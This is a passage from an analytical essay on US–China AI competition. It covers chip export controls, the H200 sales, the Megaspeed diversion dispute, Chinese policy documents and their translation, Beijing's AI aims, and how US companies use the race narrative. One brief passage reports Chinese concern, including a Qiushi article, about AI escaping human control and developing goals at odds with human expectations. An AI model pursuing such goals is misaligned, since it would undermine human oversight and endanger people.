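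The stated reason was to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. BIS said the conditions would help ensure that China's computing capabilities didn't exceed America's, which is a much weaker aim than gaining the largest possible lead. The government also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Taiwan makes them, but they had to pass through the United States for testing, so the government could tax them on their way to China.

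### Does selling older chips keep China dependent?

The administration has a serious argument that selling chips to China doesn't contradict its talk of a race. It says that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will spend their money on Huawei's instead, which will help Huawei improve. Selling them older American chips keeps them writing software for Nvidia's chips and gives Nvidia revenue it can spend on its next generation. Washington also keeps the option of cutting off the supply later.

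Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, for Axios, that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that such sales were good for national security. Huang could be right even though his company stood to gain. Engineers who have built their systems on Nvidia's software would need time and money to switch, so individual companies could really be dependent on it.

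The argument is less convincing for China as a whole. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, while Beijing's push for its own chips doesn't seem to have slowed. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying some permitted chips. Washington's power to cut off the supply gives Beijing more reason to make its own, since the reversals over the H20 showed that a permitted chip may not stay permitted.

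The H200 decision is compatible with wanting to win. Selling China a chip that is a generation old resembles US policy before 2022, when officials tried to keep China behind but not as far behind as possible. Such a policy makes sense if the race is a long competition for customers. An official who expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the other would have little reason to give up months of lead for future sales.

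### Who decided to restrict chips in November 2026?

American chips can also help Chinese companies without entering China, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad or own subsidiaries there. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether those subsidiaries needed licences for top chips. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that they did, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Orders from Southeast Asia had surged in the meantime, though nobody knows how many of those chips went to Chinese firms. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tougher controls, pointed out that companies could keep using chips they had bought without a licence. A government determined to deny China computing power would probably not have left this unclear for a year.

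The issue became a scandal in November. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led the company.

Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned of a trade war, but Bessent, Rubio, the defence secretary and the trade representative all wanted to go ahead, and Trump agreed with them. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back".

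Most of this account seems to come from Lutnick's opponents, who had a reason to leak it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). But officials made parts of the dispute public. Bessent told reporters that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

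The new rule is the best evidence of the split. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Commerce probably would not have credited the rule to others if it were proud of it.

The rule's stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands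 of chips that a leading model may need. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Online retailers and social media companies have an exemption, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The rule is hard to reconcile with the argument about dependence. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends more on American technology than one that owns them in Shanghai, because the data centre can cut off its access at once. Since January, BIS had reviewed H200 exports to China case by case, but its default was still to refuse the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. One possible reason is that data centres abroad can hold newer chips than China is allowed to buy, and inspectors can't easily tell who is using them.

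The rule is also hard to reconcile with the market-share explanation. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS considers those countries likely routes to China. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reports that the former official Saif Khan had already predicted at an event in June that countries seeking control over their own AI would become somewhat more likely to choose Chinese models. But the rule exempts qualifying American-owned buyers in the five countries, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The government was willing to lose some chip sales but still cared about American business.

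Beijing could easily have taken the rule's timing as a message. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and a departure from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Congress was also pressing for tougher controls, so the administration might have acted that week even without a summit.

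Officials were just as divided over Chinese models. A senior White House official told WIRED that the argument had "ten sides". After Kimi K3 appeared in July, the White House accused its maker of copying American technology but defended open models in general. Bessent, Lutnick and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating sanctions and bans, then backed off after objections from Silicon Valley (The Decoder, *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*).

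Disagreement among officials explains American chip policy since 2025 better than any single plan does. But they have mostly argued about how to stay ahead of China, not whether to. Winning the race may be a real aim for all of them, even though the government has no agreed strategy.

### Money and rules at home

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compared the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, which makes it sound like the project the commission had wanted, but the order didn't make AGI or superintelligence a goal. It directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials.

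In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI work under the mission. That is about a three-thousandth of the trillion dollars American companies might spend on data centres and computing in 2027. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. The federal government has spent more on chip factories, for which Congress approved $39 billion in subsidies in 2022.

The lack of a visible government AGI project is only weak evidence that officials don't expect a decisive race. Private companies are already spending far more than Congress is likely to approve, so the government could choose to help them with land, permits and electricity instead of starting its own project. Some federal spending is also secret.

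A government focused on reaching superintelligence first would probably also try to recruit foreign researchers, since much of the best talent comes from abroad. In September 2025, Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. He was willing to make hiring them more expensive for the sake of his immigration policy.

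Domestic regulation provides the best evidence that race language serves other purposes. The Action Plan put deregulation first and proposed no new federal rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, citing a race with adversaries. Beating China was a useful argument for a policy that many in his party and the industry already wanted.

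But the administration's restrictions on Nvidia's sales and its openness to new controls at home suggest that deregulation was not its main purpose. By May 2026, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models before their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, who expected others to match it. The prospect of Chinese laboratories catching up added to their alarm, although it could have served as an argument against any delay.

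## Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

Americans who oppose slowing down AI development often argue that China would carry on regardless. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about this argument. They disagreed about what Chinese leaders and laboratories are trying to do.

Documents Beijing writes for domestic readers are better evidence of its priorities than speeches abroad. Provincial officials decide what to build and subsidise partly on the basis of what Beijing tells them, so it would lose more by misleading them than by misleading foreign diplomats. But Chinese officials know that foreigners read these documents too, and a small secret project wouldn't need to appear in them.

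### What Beijing tells foreigners

On 26 July 2025, the day Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划). The plan promoted open-source AI, help for developing countries and international cooperation on safety. According to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, the plan was released through the Shanghai conference, not directly by the government, and is more useful as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading than as a set of orders.

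China had already said much of this in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wasil and Durgin quote. There it called for open-source sharing, said that "no country should be left behind", and supported discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. By 2025 it was proposing an organisation of its own, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China has held this position too long to have invented it for one summit, but it has given up very little by repeating it.

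Some Chinese scholars reject the idea of a race when they write for foreigners. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls the idea "deeply misleading" and argues that talk of a race rewards speed over safety and makes even precautions look aggressive. She may well be right, but her argument is weak evidence about the Chinese government's plans, because a government that was racing and had fallen behind would also want Americans to stop treating AI as a race.

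### What Beijing tells its own officials

Chinese leaders have talked at home about competing in AI for years. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划). Its goals for 2030 were for China's AI theory, technology and applications to reach world-leading levels and for its core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. English versions of the plan usually describe the 2030 goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation centre", but the Chinese wording is less definite, and several other important terms are also hard to translate.

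| Chinese term | Usual English version | Where it appears | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 世界主要人工智能创新中心 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | The 2017 plan | 主要 can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no word for "the", so the goal could be first place or a place among the leaders |
| 通用人工智能 | Artificial general intelligence | A Politburo statement of April 2023, urging attention to its development | The same words can mean "general-purpose AI", which includes ordinary chatbots |
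| 制高点 | Commanding heights | Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2018, and the Party's five-year plan proposals of 2025 | In 2018 Xi meant key technologies, but in 2025 the Party meant the use of AI in industry |
| 自立自强 | Self-reliance and self-strengthening | The Politburo's AI session of April 2025 | A country can be independent of foreign technology without being ahead |
| 智能爆发 | Intelligence explosion | An article in the Party journal Qiushi, November 2026 | Some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst" |

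In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes a translation of the official account, in which Xi told colleagues to combine AI with industry, modernise traditional manufacturing and coordinate the construction of computing infrastructure. State television called for an "application-oriented approach" (应用导向) in its headline. Xi also told them to face up to China's gaps in basic theory and key technologies, and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software.

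In the same session he said AI could be an international public good (国际公共产品) that benefits humanity. So Beijing uses cooperative language at home as well as abroad. The domestic version adds instructions to catch up and become independent, which Chinese diplomats tend to leave out.

In August 2025, the State Council backed the emphasis on applications with targets in its detailed guidelines for the AI Plus programme (人工智能+). It wanted adoption of AI agents and new kinds of smart device to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It isn't clear how officials would measure adoption, but provincial governors who want Beijing's approval would know to put AI into factories and hospitals.

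China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026–30 in March 2026. The Party had set the plan's direction the previous October, in proposals that called for AI Plus throughout the economy and "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies that included chips, machine tools and basic software. AI models were not on the list. The Party treated dependence on foreign suppliers as the emergency and didn't describe the American lead in AI models that way.

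Xi has discouraged some AI investment. In July 2025 he asked a conference on urban policy whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He probably would not have asked that if he wanted the largest possible national effort regardless of cost.

None of these documents sets a date for reaching AGI or superintelligence, but Chinese officials do take the dangers of very advanced AI seriously. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers warn about. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an article in the journal Qiushi warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China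 specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language of its kind in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Four readings of China's aims

The most common view among the specialists cited here is that China puts adoption before AGI. Kyle Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" on the Brookings podcast, meaning that it takes AI very seriously without making AGI its overriding goal. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that Americans judge each advance by whether it brings AGI closer, while China's political leaders don't assume that advances should be judged that way. VandeHei (2026) adds in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials want widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

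At a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025, a Chinese expert from a leading university said there was some interest in AGI but that it wasn't driving Party policy (Kulacki 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*). This is one unnamed person's opinion, given to a foreign audience. The AI Plus targets are better evidence of policy because officials have to act on them.

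Beijing's relative calm also supports this reading. Rinehart describes a Washington event where Harry Krejsa, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked why AI had not done more to destabilise relations between the two countries. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and believed what some American laboratories say, he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable". China has protested against chip controls and retaliated with its own controls on rare earths, but has not visibly treated the American lead as an emergency. Xi may not believe the laboratories, or he may be alarmed but see no advantage in showing it while China is behind.

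Others suspect that China is pursuing AGI quietly, or by methods that Americans overlook. Researchers at CSET, including William Hannas, argued in January 2025 that Wuhan was using AI throughout urban life partly as an alternative route to AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city of Beijing supports, has pursued AGI since 2020. In 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, urged China to give AGI the importance it once gave to nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

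These programmes are public, so they are better evidence of ambition than of secrecy. Some are less ambitious than their English names suggest. In May 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能, usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", but they dealt largely with computing power, data and support for large language models. Zhu's proposal also doesn't seem to have won over the country's political elite. Most delegates at the national legislature's 2024 session saw AGI as a distant goal, according to a ChinaTalk account that Rinehart quotes.

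Limits on AI researchers' foreign travel also fit this reading, though they are as ambiguous as the official advice to avoid the United States. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab whom Thompson quotes, argues that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge from robots that learn in the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Each vision reflects what the country already has, namely factories in China and advanced chips in the United States. American analysts watching for one enormous training run could therefore miss a Chinese AGI project that looked like a robotics programme.

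There is less secrecy than one would expect of an all-out state effort. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that neither secrecy nor controls on technology have reached the levels of the nuclear arms race. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limit this conclusion to China's public behavior and warn that China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was doing so.

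China may also be hedging. Beijing could concentrate on adoption and chips while letting companies and cities explore AGI, so that it could move quickly if AGI turned out to be near. This would explain why the Politburo took an interest in 通用人工智能 in 2023 without setting a target date. Hedging would also be cheap for Beijing, because private investors bear much of the cost. But hedging could explain almost any mix of policies. The explanation is most useful when Beijing has to give up one goal for another, as it did over American chips.

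The remaining possibility is that companies and the state want different things. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang was still committed to that goal. He had a reason to sound ambitious to investors, but in 2024 he said DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise money, so fundraising doesn't explain both statements.

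Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, telling the company's annual technology conference that AGI was certain to arrive but would be only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence (超级人工智能) able to improve itself. Alibaba's shares rose by about 9 percent in Hong Kong that day. Wu was promoting a company that sells the computing power such systems would need, so the speech is weak evidence on its own. His plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years is stronger evidence, though Alibaba would also need data centres to serve customers who only want chatbots.

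Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that he was an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously. He noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is AGI, and that other companies have told investors they hope to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu, however, does seem to believe in superintelligence.

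Even companies that want AGI may not expect to build it first. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies solve the hard problems of safety and security, then build on their work. That strategy gives a company good reason to stay close behind the Americans, but less reason to take great risks to overtake them.

### Lack of will or lack of chips?

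Chinese organisations spend far less on AI than American ones. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a ratio of almost 12 to one. That ratio exaggerates the gap because the figures leave out most state funding and large companies' spending on their own data centres. Bank of America estimated that all Chinese capital spending on AI would reach between $84 billion and $98 billion in 2025, with the government providing more than half. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year. Not all of that was for AI, but the totals suggest a gap of about four to one. Construction and engineers also cost less in China, so the gap in what the money buys is smaller still.

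China's lower spending on AI could mean that it doesn't care about superintelligence, or that it can't buy enough chips or raise enough money. R. David Edelman suggested on the Brookings podcast that a few American technology companies probably have more spare cash than the Communist Party can mobilise for AI, though he invited others to check the arithmetic. If he is right, even a determined Chinese government might be unable to match American spending.

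For the companies, a shortage of chips seems to be the more important limit. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. By the end of 2025, foreign media were reporting that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang confirmed that Chinese customers had placed orders. Reuters put the price at about $27,000 a chip, which would make the orders worth:

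2,000,000 × $27,000 = $54 billion

That is more than twice the $24 billion that Bank of America expected Chinese internet companies to spend on AI in all of 2025. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so true demand was probably lower. But the companies would not have ordered nearly this much unless they wanted to build larger AI systems.

Smuggling is another sign of unmet demand. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) said that DeepSeek now had to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips to train its models. The committee was arguing against H200 sales and wanted to show that export controls worked, but people usually smuggle chips only if they need them.

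Chinese chip factories can't yet fill the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C is somewhat slower than Nvidia's H200. Chan doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's, though he thinks Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more of them together. He also thinks its chips may be good enough for running models, if not for training the largest ones.

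China has also wasted some of its computing power. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80 percent of newly built capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centres that were often badly located or unsuited to customers' needs. A national project to build superintelligence would presumably have tried to take over any usable chips in them.

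Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress both to industry constraints and to Beijing's policy focus. It is hard to distinguish the effects of these two causes using spending figures alone. Beijing's response when the United States offered it more chips is better evidence of the role each plays.

### Why did Beijing hold back from buying American chips?

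When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. In August, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a ban and says Beijing wanted local companies to prioritize Huawei's chips.

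The H200 was a much more attractive offer, but for months nobody in China received one. In April 2026, Lutnick said Beijing had not yet let companies buy it, because it wanted to support China's own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*. Semafor's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China* reported that there were still no sales when Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May.

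The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China came by July. Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few" deliveries and that the number of chips was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, despite having approvals.

The US had approved far more chips than China received. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Tencent had run its whole allocation for 90 days at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, it could have done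 about 4.7 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly twice the total for the 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example.

There are at least four explanations for why so few of these chips arrived, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing values self-reliance more than speed | It told companies to favour domestic chips and, according to Reuters, required new state-funded data centres to use them | Chinese companies went on renting Nvidia chips abroad |
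| Beijing was bargaining for something better | After it turned down the H20, Washington offered a chip six times as powerful | It still held back after getting that offer |
| Beijing feared tampering | Its regulator questioned Nvidia, and American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location | Companies kept using the Nvidia chips they already had |
| Delays on the American side | Nvidia says licensing took more than half a year, and it moved factory capacity to newer chips | By May the United States had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but none had been sold |

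Much of the evidence that Beijing blocked the H200 comes from American officials. Lutnick and Kessler had a reason to stress it, because they were defending a policy that many in Congress opposed, and saying that hardly any chips had gone to China helped their case. Trump had less to gain from saying so, because he had approved the sales and wanted the government to profit from them. Yet after the May summit he said that China had chosen to develop its own chips instead, according to ABS News Service's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

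Trump added that "something could happen" later, which is consistent with the bargaining explanation. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, some experts had seen the H20 ban as a tactic for getting better chips. If so, it worked, and Beijing may have hoped to repeat it with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remained banned. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides did not discuss export controls at the May summit. This is slight evidence against the bargaining explanation, although officials could have raised the subject elsewhere.

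Hurt pride may also have contributed to China's rejection of the H20. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had offended Chinese leaders and helped turn them against the chip. But the remark also gave them a practical reason to refuse it, since he had openly described the dependence they were trying to escape.

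Fear of tampering probably explains some of the caution in government and military systems, but it explains the policy as a whole less well. If Beijing seriously believed that Nvidia's chips contained hidden switches, it would want the chips removed from important private data centres too, and there is little sign that it ordered this on a large scale.

Self-reliance is the simplest explanation, because it fits both the Politburo's instructions and the treatment of the two chips. It is also the hardest to reconcile with a state-led race to superintelligence. A government in such a race could have bought American chips while building its own. Huawei would still have sold everything it could make, because demand far exceeded its output. The 880,000 approved chips would have more than doubled the supply from Huawei's planned 2026 production of its leading chip.

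Beijing had a reason to refuse the chips anyway, which was to avoid the dependence on Nvidia that American officials hoped for. But avoiding that dependence matters mainly to a government that expects the competition to last many years. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough by 2028 would surely have taken the chips.

The decision is strong evidence that the Chinese government isn't trying to build superintelligence first, at least on the timetable that some American laboratories expect. It doesn't show that Chinese companies lack ambition, since they tried to buy the chips. The state seems to want adoption and independence most, while several leading companies want AGI and would move faster if they could. Beijing may also be hedging, because a domestic chip industry would be useful if it later decided to race.

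A modest secret project is harder to rule out. Tens of thousands of chips could be enough for one, and China has many times that number from Huawei, smuggling and earlier imports. There is no good public evidence that such a project exists, but there probably wouldn't be much even if it did.

### Similar plans behind different rhetoric

If Beijing is mainly interested in adoption and markets, its aims may be closer to Washington's than the two governments' speeches suggest. Just Security argues that the AI plans both governments published in July 2025 have much in common. Both want to spread AI through their own economies, promote AI exports and open-source models, and manage the risks without holding back development.

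The two countries reached this position from different starting points. The Biden administration had concentrated on the most capable models, while the Trump administration put more emphasis on adopting AI in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. China had spent several years restraining its technology companies, partly for ideological reasons, before loosening some of those controls to revive its economy. American policy became less cautious about safety, while Chinese documents slowly began to include more about the risks of advanced AI. The American plan was still more detailed than the Chinese one, naming specific dangers and the agencies responsible for testing for them.

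Both governments also want other countries to use their technology. The United States planned to sell complete packages of chips, models and software to countries that would join its AI alliance. China offered open models, which users can download and run themselves, and a new international organisation. On this view, the two countries are racing, but for productivity and foreign customers. That matches Sriram Krishnan's remark about market share and Kenton Thibaut's view that China's offers to cooperate are part of the competition.

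Just Security compares what the two governments wrote, and acknowledges that budgets, staff and infrastructure will matter more than the plans. The two countries differ most in frontier AI. US companies that openly want superintelligence can raise hundreds of billions of dollars and buy the best chips. Their Chinese counterparts have less money, and the Chinese government has been reluctant to let them buy even the second-best chips.

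## Why do American AI companies invoke China, and do their own plans match?

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent it 15 pages of advice. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead was narrowing. He asked for five sets of policies and cited China in support of each.

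| Subject | Claim about China | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | China gains when American companies must obey state rules that are harder to enforce against Chinese ones | Exemption from state rules on the security of advanced models for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership |
| Chips | China will press poorer countries to adopt its AI | Strict controls on China, but no caps on computing power for friendly countries |
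| Copyright | Chinese developers will use copyrighted material whatever the law says | Protection for the right to train models on it |
| Energy and data centres | Investors' money will go to Chinese-backed projects if America is slow | Tax credits, loans, purchase guarantees and exemptions from environmental review |
| Government contracts | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | Faster security approvals and money for custom national security models |

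Some of these requests follow from the claims better than others. A country that is short of electricity will probably build AI faster if it approves power lines faster. The copyright argument is weaker. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lost their legal right to use it, the race would be "effectively over". But American companies could pay for much of that material, which would reduce their profits more than it would weaken their models.

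Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both used the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was well known.

In May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the outcome would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Microsoft, which sells computing power worldwide, had been asking the administration to loosen the Diffusion Rule's limits on chip exports to many countries.

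Meta has made similar arguments since at least 2018. That year senators questioned its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead".

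Meta also told the White House in March 2025 that open-source models were essential to beating China. It was then the leading American developer of such models. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He cited safety, but Chinese competition had not weakened since March.

### Why do Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite things?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say America must stay ahead of China, but Huang wants to sell China more chips, while Amodei wants fewer sold there.

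On 5 November 2025, Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." He complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips. Later that day he said China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that Huang might have a vested interest. Huang's two statements differ on who will win, but both support fewer American regulations and more sales abroad.

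Huang resigned in November 2026 over the Megaspeed affair but was chief executive again by early December. In remarks prepared for Congress, he still argued that Nvidia should be able to sell to China, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

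The smuggling may have been extensive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China, which would be about a million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Huang may not have known this in 2025, but his denial helped his case against tighter controls, and Nvidia had little commercial reason to look harder.

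Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the case for tighter controls. It says that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and prevented them from training on the output of American models. It also argues that a close race would be more dangerous, because companies would release models faster and governments would hesitate to regulate. These measures would also help Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and doesn't want them to copy its models.

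Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about what China would do without American chips. Nvidia says Chinese developers would switch to Huawei and make it stronger. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the export controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Informed people can disagree about this, but each company has reached the conclusion that is better for its revenue.

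### Is the race story self-serving?

Critics say companies promote the idea of a race because it gets them what they want, and there is plenty of evidence that companies use it this way. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. Among other things, it opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

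The critics add that companies would want looser rules and government contracts even if China had no AI industry. This is surely true of most of the requests, and Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony shows that the companies' argument about China depends little on the state of Chinese AI.

Transformer also argues that China isn't running the race American companies describe. It notes that Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" towards AGI in its five-year plan of March 2026. That limited commitment is consistent with Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy American chips, but not with the ambitions of companies such as DeepSeek.

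Even if the race is real, deregulation may be a bad way to win it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules slow companies down, and the extra speed would do more for national security than the rules would. He rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and that well-designed rules can help companies by making their obligations clear. He also argues that weaker oversight would make it easier for attackers to use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

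Abiri argues persuasively that a few months of extra speed wouldn't be worth giving up lasting protections. But his figures measure test scores, and they don't show that the American lead is disappearing. Epoch AI's finding of a seven-month average lag shows that a short lead can persist for years.

Even if the critics are right on every point, they have shown only that companies have a motive to exaggerate. Executives may still believe what they say. People who worry about China may also choose to work where they can do something about it. Tarun Chhabra, who now speaks for Anthropic on national security, told senators that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025). He held much the same view before he joined the company, when he helped to establish the Biden administration's chip controls.

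Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a more ambiguous case. In 2024 he published an essay warning that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. He then started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund would lose money if he were wrong about the growth of AI, so he probably believes that AI will grow as he predicts. But the fund could make money whether or not China was a threat, so his investments don't show whether he believes his warning about China.

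A statement that helps a company's business is very weak evidence of whether the company is sincere. Positions that cost it money, and documents it didn't expect to publish, can be stronger evidence.

### Which positions have cost the companies money?

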